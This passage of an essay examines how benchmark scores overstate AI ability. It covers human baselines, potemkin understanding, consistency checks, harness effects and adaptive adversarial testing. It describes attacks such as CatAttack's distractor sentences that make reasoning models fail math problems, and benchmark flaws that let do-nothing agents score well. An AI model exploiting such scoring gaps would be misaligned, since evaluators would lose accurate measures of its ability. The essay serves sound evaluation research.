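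People and systems had mostly answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the systems took the full test and people answered 100 questions, or about 3% of it. People scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. The standard error of the human score alone is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 3.1 points

so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, people answered 500 questions and the best system led by 2.4 points. That is about twice the standard error, so the evidence of a real difference is better there.

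Motivation may have mattered too. The workers who set the human score on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. In chess, people did not call IBM's Deep Blue better than humans until it beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. A system that outscores poorly paid online workers may be useful, but it has met a much lower standard.

Some of the answer keys were also wrong. In one question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful person would lose a point on this question, while a system trained on similar questions may learn the key writers' habits.

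Declerck and colleagues say that these practices hold people's scores down and help the systems. One common practice works the other way. On most of the tasks, the human score comes from a majority vote, often among five workers. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

of the time. A system that scores 90% would then beat the typical worker easily and still fall short of the "human" baseline. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman language ability, but they also say that without fair comparisons nobody could claim that humans were still better.

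### Whether tests written for people work on models

A fair human score would show who did better on the test, but not whether the result means the same thing for a model as for a person. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal it. A model might pass the same questions while misunderstanding haikus in a way that no person does.

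To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A keystone S is a smallest set of texts such that

for every f in F_h: if f = f* on all of S, then f = f* on all of X

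A person who gets the keystone right therefore understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the keystone right but its f differs from f* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues state that human tests are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand things as people do. Their formal result is weaker. It says that a keystone works for models *if* F_l = F_h. All the test actually needs is that

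no f in F_l agrees with f* on S and differs from it elsewhere

A model could misunderstand haikus in a way no human would and still get exam questions about them wrong, which would reveal the misunderstanding. So inhuman mistakes don't invalidate a test by themselves, but they do mean that someone has to check whether the test still detects misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues ran two experiments to check this.

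In the first, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then had to use them. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

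The third kind of task, deciding whether an example fits the concept, has a reported failure rate of 55%, but the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time. The question has two possible answers, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make random guessing count as a 100% failure rate.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they don't report how often people fail the same tasks. Some of these tasks are not trivial. One set involves judging whether posts from an online advice forum show particular psychological biases, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree with an expert about a real post. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against judging a machine by an inflated idea of what people can do, an error it calls "anthropofabulation".

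The formal definition has a similar problem because it requires f to equal f* on every relevant text, and nobody meets that standard. For example, people who understand what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables. Researchers can treat such slips as accidents rather than as part of a person's interpretation, but then they have to do the same for models.

A consistency test needs no human baseline because it compares a model with itself. The model writes an example or a non-example of a concept and later says which it is. The score is twice the rate at which the model contradicts itself. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so they contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so far less often, scoring 0.04 and 0.03.

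In the other experiment, a model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The average rate of disagreement was 31%, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but when grading, it did not agree with its own answer.

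Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a disagreement means the model made an error in either answering or grading. But the error may be a slip in reasoning rather than a misunderstanding of the concept. The two consistency tests also rank the same models very differently. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself on the first but scored 0.66 on the second, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the worst on the first and among the best three on the second. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their results should agree more closely.

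The argument is still a good reason not to treat an exam score as proof of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a sample of exam questions should score about 95% on others drawn in the same way. But it is doubtful that the score shows the model can do everything a person with that score could do.

### Old failures and unfair conditions

Critics of superhuman claims can make the opposite mistake and underrate models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that researchers kept citing failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. For example, papers from 2020 still cited the result of Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with decoy sentences as a fact about "current deep learning systems", although the decoys lowered newer models' scores by less than half as much as the original models' scores.

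The table sets the scores that Bowman collected beside the human results from the original experiment. The drops are in F1 points.

| | Year | Score without decoys | Drop with the worst decoy | Drop with a random decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 42 | 31 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 23 | 15 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 20 | 12 |
| People | 2017 | 92.6 | 13.1 | 3.4 |

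With the human drop subtracted, the weakness specific to the models shrank from about 28 points to about 8 in two years. But the newer models were tested on decoys from 2017, and KataGo networks have done well against old attacks and then lost to new ones. The table is therefore good evidence that this weakness had shrunk, but weaker evidence about brittleness in general.

Delays in publication make outdated claims likely. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. Critiques of superhuman claims can also be outdated. Declerck and colleagues mention a set of mathematics questions on which people scored 87% and systems 54.2%, but that gap doesn't measure how today's models perform. Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and others of its generation, so someone would have to repeat the experiment to find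 the failure rates of the leading models of 2026.

Bowman also warns against reading too much into tests that consist only of questions a model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a test of its own mistakes, just as a careful person would score zero on a test of the questions where they disagreed with the answer key. A model's low score on such a test therefore does not show that people are better.

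Some failures come from the conditions of the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know that things fall but are too clumsy to show it with their hands.

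Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and illustrates each with experiments on image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, while people notice nothing. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
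- Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, but they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same kinds of labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. Most of the alternatives came at random from the list, however, which made the program's answer easier to pick.
- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object in a small patch of an image until the patch shrinks past a certain point, and then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to decline gradually, but only because the researchers had chosen patches that suited people. With patches chosen for programs, they failed suddenly too.

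One difference remained after this kind of scrutiny. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither poor visual acuity nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the result.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models, which helps sort the failures researchers have found in them. The near-zero scores of models that copied misspelled names into their programs mostly reflect performance. At least some of the failures on rotated chess positions do too, as they became much rarer in plain English.

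KataGo's misjudgement of rings is more like the failure to tell same from different. The program receives the exact position and the rules, and in five test positions it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Nothing in the test seems to be hiding an ability to judge rings. Firestone's distinction also applies to successes, since a person and a machine can reach the same score for different reasons.

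### People can be exploited too

If a single reliable exploit disproves superiority, the comparison should include exploits against people. Nobody can play millions of games against a fixed copy of a Go professional, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did something similar with a much simpler task. Participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a happy face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, an adversary decided which squares would earn a reward. Its aim was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

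The method resembles the attack on KataGo. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict human choices, using data from 484 people. They froze this network and trained the adversary against it, then tested the adversary on 157 new people. The adversary placed rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. Dezfouli and colleagues report that adversaries also succeeded in two other tasks, including a social exchange game.

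The result shows that an adversary can learn to steer people by training on a model of them, without practising on a real person. It doesn't show a blunder like KataGo's, because the adversary controlled the rewards, which no Go player can do. People who chose the target were also following the evidence they had seen, since that square had rewarded them more often when they tried it. An observer with the same information would have had no reason to correct them, whereas even a beginner can see that KataGo should save its ring.

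Comparisons on the same material suggest that people are harder to mislead than machines, at least in some settings. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* finds that altered images sway people's judgements but affect machines far more. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* gave people and language-model agents the same decisions, with default options, recommendations and other cues that might influence their choices. The agents behaved differently from people. Some decided without gathering any information, while others paid heavily for far more information than they needed.

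For Go, the comparison would need equal effort to go into finding attacks against the AI and against human players. KataGo at 4,096 visits wins at most 2.7% of games against the best attack that someone can find with 2,223 GPU-days of computing. The equivalent win rate for a top professional is unknown at any computing budget. The essay's author doubted that Carlsen had any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, and thought that only another very strong player could exploit the flaws a computer might find. That seems likely for Go professionals too, especially since they can adapt after a loss, but this is a guess.

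### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| The system is better than people on this test. | People and the system answer the same questions under the same conditions. The researchers check the answer key, give confidence intervals, and say who the people were and how they combined their answers. | For much of SuperGLUE, people answered only a small part of the test, and some of the systems' leads could be chance. |
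| It is better in ordinary use. | The cases are new and come from the kind of work or play in question, with the usual variation in wording. People do the same work with the tools they normally have. In a game, the two sides play without a handicap. | Ratings and professionals' opinions strongly support the claim for KataGo, and Shin's match is consistent with it. A language model's benchmark score does not establish it. |
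| It is better against a prepared opponent. | Attackers train against the exact version in use, with a stated budget, and keep looking after the first attacks fail. Someone makes a comparable effort against people. | KataGo networks released up to May 2024 lost most of their games to new attacks at superhuman settings. Nobody has attacked a Go professional in the same way. |
| It understands the subject better. | The system explains each concept, applies it in several ways and judges its own examples consistently. People do the same tasks, and researchers rule out failures caused by the format of the test. | Mancoridis and colleagues found frequent inconsistencies in models from 2024 and early 2025, but did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. |

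## How benchmarks can be designed to expose brittleness

Designers can build ways to collect some of this evidence into a benchmark before they know which models it will test. The methods below differ in the resources they require, and most can detect either a faulty score or a conclusion that goes beyond what a sound score supports, but not both.

### Questions that models have not seen

Designers can keep some questions private or replace them regularly. A lower score on the new questions then reveals a faulty measurement, as it did for some models on GSM1k. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends that every benchmark keep a held-out set. For GSM8K, it also suggests adding a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it.

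Even private questions become less useful over time. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers try to raise their scores on one test, they end up with methods that suit that test in particular. Replacing the questions limits this, but each new set has to be as hard as the last, or scores from different years won't be comparable. Outsiders also can't check a private answer key for mistakes.

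A test can also change by accident. OSWorld, in which AI agents operate a computer, relied on live websites. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's web-browser section and lowered a leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. The paper recommends freezing the test environment at release. Designers who also want new questions can publish them in dated versions.

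New questions of the old type keep whatever shortcuts the old ones contained, and they can't reveal excessive inference from an accurate score.

### Many versions of one question

Once someone has written a template like those in GSM-Symbolic, it takes almost no work to generate more versions of a question, and a model can't pass them all by memorizing one answer. Designers can also use values that were left out of the original test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. Scores on those questions therefore don't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

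A template misses failures that depend on anything its author didn't think to vary. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but always arranged them in the same shape and memory layout. Programs that would fail with other arrangements could pass. Zhu and colleagues found the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

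Paraphrases also vary the wording, but they need to be checked. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), one language model judges whether a paraphrase asks for exactly the same information as the original, and another checks that each version implies the other. People also judged about 1,250 pairs, and agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across the datasets. If the remaining 2% to 8% were bad paraphrases, they could account for the whole drop for a model whose score fell by only two points.

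Golsefid graded most of her altered questions by how much the text had actually changed, not by the severity she had requested, because asking for a heavier paraphrase doesn't always produce one.

### Small changes that alter the right answer

A model can do well on paraphrases by ignoring small changes, as the models misled by SQuAD's decoy sentences tended to do. A contrast set detects this by pairing each question with a near copy that has a different answer. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments worked this way. A more recent example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), negates questions from six benchmarks in four ways.

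*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) combines equivalent and contrasting versions of the same question. It uses 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, one of which reverses the answer. In one family, the model is given the premises that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining. It should answer yes when asked whether the ground is wet, no when asked whether the ground is not wet, and yes when asked whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

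OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, running without reasoning, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. It answered both the base question and the reversed one correctly in 94.6% of families. That figure dropped to 84.6% when the second question instead used a double negative that left the answer unchanged, and to 72.4% when it used the contrapositive, which turns "if P, then Q" into "if not Q, then not P". The model had more trouble as the logic became more complicated, so it was not simply ignoring the word "not".

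Contrast sets mainly detect scores inflated by shortcuts. They take skilled work because someone has to determine a new answer for each altered question, and a mistake in the answer key can look like brittleness. Gu and Chen found that increasing the larger GPT-5.4's reasoning effort raised its consistency on nested negatives from 50% to 94% of question families. On questions about "all" and "some", consistency fell from 92% to 20%. The model had answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of these 250 questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the key.

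Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. The answer key may also need rechecking if any questions depend on whether "all A are B" implies that some A exist, since traditional and modern logic differ on that. Gu and Chen checked the questions by hand but did not measure how often independent checkers agreed. However, GPT-5.4 without reasoning matched the key on 98% of the same questions.

### The same questions for people

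Benchmark designers can give the altered questions to people as well as to models. Most of the rewording studies lacked this comparison, which also tests any claim that the model is better than people. Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with people.

The cost of a human baseline depends on who has to take the test. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public. They paid each person $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $13 for each of the roughly nine games tried, plus $5 for each game completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Specialists cost far more. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published research results, lists the lack of a baseline from human researchers as its main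 gap.

People's scores don't reveal whether a model has memorised the answers, and they apply only to the kind of people who took the test.

### Checks that need no answer key

Some questions have no known right answer, such as those about the future or about chess positions that no human can judge reliably. For these, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whatever the true odds are.

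Let f(x) be the system's answer to input x. A consistency check has the form

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

where P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. If P holds and Q fails, at least one of the answers is wrong, although the check can't tell which. So if a fraction v of separate pairs of answers fail, at least v/2 of all the answers are wrong.

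Fluri and colleagues applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).

- Position mirroring: if White and Black exchange set-ups, the rating should stay the same for the player in the equivalent position.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
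- Recommended moves: the rating should hardly change after the program's own choice of best move.
- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.

The program searched 400 positions for each rating. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
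|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With a draw worth half a point, a rating of v corresponds to an expected score of (1 + v)/2. A gap of 0.05 in rating is then a difference of 2.5 percentage points in expected score, which is probably harmless. A gap of 0.5 is a difference of 25 points, and about 180 of the 200,000 transformed positions had a larger gap. The rate for transformations is high partly because Fluri and colleagues compared seven versions of each position and kept the largest gap. They also used randomly generated positions without pawns, which are rare in master games.

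Some of the failures could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%.

When the program searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues exposed more of the serious failures by choosing test positions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest gaps so far. With the program searching 1,600 positions, this raised the rate of gaps above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%. These figures describe the program as it was in 2023.

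Consistency checks are easy to run, and they can show that individual answers are unreliable even when the overall record is excellent. But they can't detect mistakes that are consistent with each other. KataGo would probably misjudge a ring of stones and its mirror image in the same way, so a mirroring check would miss the weakness. Comparing ratings before and after each recommended move is more likely to reveal it, because KataGo's estimate often drops sharply just before the capture. However, the tester would still need to include positions that contain a ring.

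### Consistency in language models

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to forecast events. When they asked for the probability that something would happen and the probability that it would not, the two added up to less than 80% or more than 120% in 10.9% of cases. Paraphrasing the question changed the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases, and randomness in the model's answers accounted for less than a fifth of these large changes. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused bail at first but changed its decision after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

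A gap of 10 points matters more near certainty than near 50%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore measured inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If p is the forecast that an event will happen and q the forecast that it won't, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

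which is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.010. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by 10 points but give about 0.057, more than five times as much.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this check on 58% of question pairs based on forecasting websites. More consistent models tended to forecast better, but the strength of this link varied by check. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The team tested few forecasters, so these correlations are rough.

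A model could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything, so consistency can't replace accuracy. Improving one kind of consistency also doesn't reliably improve the others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small language model to forecast and then ran some of the same checks. By the betting measure, inconsistency between paraphrases fell by 33%, but inconsistency under negation rose by 46%.

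### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness can change a score far more than changing the wording does. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the private games of ARC-AGI-3. The score depends on how few actions a player needs to complete a level, compared with the median for people who completed it.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between actions and condensed long histories so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

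| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best result from six settings, and they come from different effort levels. Switching the harness changed the score by 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 points at high effort. The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter.

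OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July. The harness used at the time discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support this explanation.

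ARC Prize argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI argues that a test should retain a model's reasoning because OpenAI's products do. The 62.7% is the better figure for choosing between models, because other models face the same conditions. The 99.9% is better for judging what Astra can do in these games with OpenAI's memory features, but it isn't comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets published this comparison, including TNW itself.

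The gap is also an imperfect measure of brittleness, because people might do worse too if they lost their train of thought after every move. People in ARC Prize's tests could remember their earlier thinking, and nobody seems to have tested people who couldn't.

The comparison with humans also needs care. ARC Prize says humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, though the median excludes people who never finished the level. This is strong evidence that Astra is efficient at these games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

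### A report to replace the single score

For a benchmark with several versions of each question, a fuller report would state the exact model and harness and give five results:

1. The mean score over all versions.
2. The spread, from the lowest-scoring wording to the highest.
3. The score on the worst group of questions, with the groups fixed in advance.
4. The share of questions that the model gets right in every version.
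5. How often the ranking of the models changes from one wording to another.

Suppose two models answer ten questions, each in four wordings. Five of the questions are plain and five contain negatives. The invented results in the table show how many wordings of each question each model answered correctly.

| | Plain questions | Questions with negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 2, 0 |
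| Model B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 |

In the original wording A gets nine questions right and B eight. In the other three wordings A gets eight, seven and six, and B gets nine, eight and seven. The report would then read:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 90% | 80% |
| Mean over four wordings | 75% | 80% |
| Lowest to highest wording | 60–90% | 70–90% |
| Worst group (negatives) | 55% | 75% |
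| Right in every wording | 50% | 70% |
| Wordings in which it leads | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

A leads by ten points on the usual score and trails on every other score. Someone who only uses the original wording should still choose A. Ten questions would be far too few for a real decision, so each result also needs a confidence interval.

Gu and Chen's results include a real case that is nearly as stark. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9% on the base questions and o4-mini scored 98.6%, a difference of one question in 350 that could easily be chance. But o4-mini got every version right in 96.9% of families, compared with 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, a difference too large to be chance.

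The share of questions a model gets right in every version depends on the number of versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right will get all the versions right only about 77% of the time if there are five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Reports should therefore state the number of versions, and readers shouldn't compare this share between benchmarks that use different numbers of versions. A small group of questions can also have the lowest score by chance.

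The gap between a model's best and worst scores across versions of a prompt can reveal more brittleness than its largest drop. When Romanou and colleagues padded prompts, Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop averaged 1.9 points, but the gap averaged 3.3 points because some of the padding raised its score.

Even this fuller report covers only the cases in the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to measure.

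### Whether designers follow the guidance

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and turned their findings into a checklist. They recommend that designers define the ability they are measuring, isolate it from other skills, choose representative questions, and disclose any reuse of older tests. They also recommend that designers prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify their conclusions from the scores.

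Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. For 12.3%, the designers used whatever questions were easy to obtain. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests in which a model acts through tools. Its two main conditions are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the scoring should count a task as complete only if the agent completed it. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

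In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks were intentionally impossible, and an agent passed these by leaving everything unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% and beat one built on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent before release takes little effort and reveals this kind of inflated score. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, and report that this reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points.

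Both reviews cover benchmarks that predate the checklists, so they show why designers needed guidance but not whether they have followed it since. At least one recent benchmark has followed it. *Automating ML for Science* reports how its benchmark meets the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The benchmark keeps the final test data from the agent, has a separate agent calculate the scores, checks for cheating, and reports how much results vary between runs. This is the designers' assessment of their own work, and one case can't show how common the practice has become.

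## How to search for failures in a particular model

Benchmark designers choose their questions before they know which models will take the test, so they can miss a weakness that only one model has. In adaptive testing, the tester chooses each new case based on how the model has failed so far, much as the cyclic adversary learned from its games against KataGo.

### The procedure and its counterpart in Go

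| Step | With a language model | In Go |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the target | Choose one version of the model and a task with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. | Freeze the victim's network. |
| 2. Search | Let a program or human testers alter the questions, guided by the model's earlier answers. | Let the adversary try moves and learn from the results. |
| 3. Select | Keep the alterations that cause errors, and discard any that change the question's meaning. | Reinforce the moves that lead to wins. The rules exclude illegal ones. |
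| 4. Confirm | Try the surviving alterations on questions that played no part in the search. | Play new games after the adversary has stopped learning. |
| 5. Repair and repeat | Retrain or patch the model, then run a new search. | Train the victim on the attack, then train a new adversary. |

The new search in step 5 is essential, since KataGo's defences stopped known attacks and then failed against new ones.

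The analogy is weakest at step 3. In Go, any legal move is fair and the rules settle who won. With an altered question, someone has to judge whether it still means the same, and a search tends to collect the cases where that judgement was wrong. Suppose that 2% of alterations accidentally change the correct answer, so that a sensible reply counts as an error, and that 1% of the sound alterations cause real errors. Out of 10,000 alterations, the search keeps 200 faulty ones and 98 sound ones, so the share of its finds that are worthless is

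200 / 298 ≈ 67%

even though 98% of all the alterations were sound. People should therefore check the alterations that the search has kept, not a random sample of everything it tried.

A Go opponent can also respond to each of the victim's moves for hundreds of turns, while most tests of language models alter a question once. These tests may miss failures that appear only in a longer exchange.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

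*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, a method of searching for text that makes the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 get mathematics problems wrong. R1 writes long reasoning before each answer, so querying it thousands of times is slow and expensive. The team therefore attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the successful alterations on R1. Early KataGo networks had played a similar role in training the Go adversary.

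The team started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, OpenAI's GPT-4o added text before or after the problem, V3 answered, and another model compared its answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o received the answer and tried again, up to 20 times. V3 got 574 of the 1,618 problems wrong this way, or 35%. R1 got 114 of those 574 altered problems wrong.

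When people checked R1's errors, they found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. In about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the correct one. That leaves

114 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 55

real failures, fewer than half of those that the automatic check had counted.

From these, the team picked three pieces of text that can be added after any problem. The first is advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, the second is a statement that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the third is a question about whether the answer could be around 175.

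Some of these are less irrelevant than they look. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the opening cost in 10 months. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. With the advice about saving added, V3 answered $4,625, which is

1,500 + 2,500 / 0.8

or the revenue she would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used only the rest to recover the cost. V3 had apparently taken the advice as a condition of the problem, and some people might too. The suggestion of 175 is also a hint, though a bad one. R1 followed it on a geometry problem whose answer is 61, after its reasoning had run to about seven times the original length.

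Rajeev and colleagues then added each sentence to 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often R1, and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, gave wrong answers. I have assumed that the paper numbers the sentences in the order it introduces them.

| Added sentence | R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Around 175" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
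| Failure with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The sentence about cats had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. The abstract also gives an increase of more than 300%, but R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%. These results come from the March 2025 version, which the team revised that July.

### The worst of many tries

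In the last row of the table, each model has three chances to fail, and the extra chances alone raise the failure rate. The failure rate rises for the same reason whenever a tester tries many alterations and reports the worst result.

Take a model with a true accuracy of 80%, and test it on 20 independent samples of 400 questions, each with a different harmless rewording. The standard error of each score is

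√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or 2 points. The lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst score will be about

80 − 1.87 × 2 ≈ 76.3%

This is 3.7 points too low, with no brittleness at all. The bias grows as the tester tries more rewordings:

| Rewordings tried | Average shortfall of the worst score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 points |
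| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |

Using the same 400 questions for every rewording reduces the bias, because an unusually hard set of questions then lowers all the scores, but random variation in the model's answers remains.

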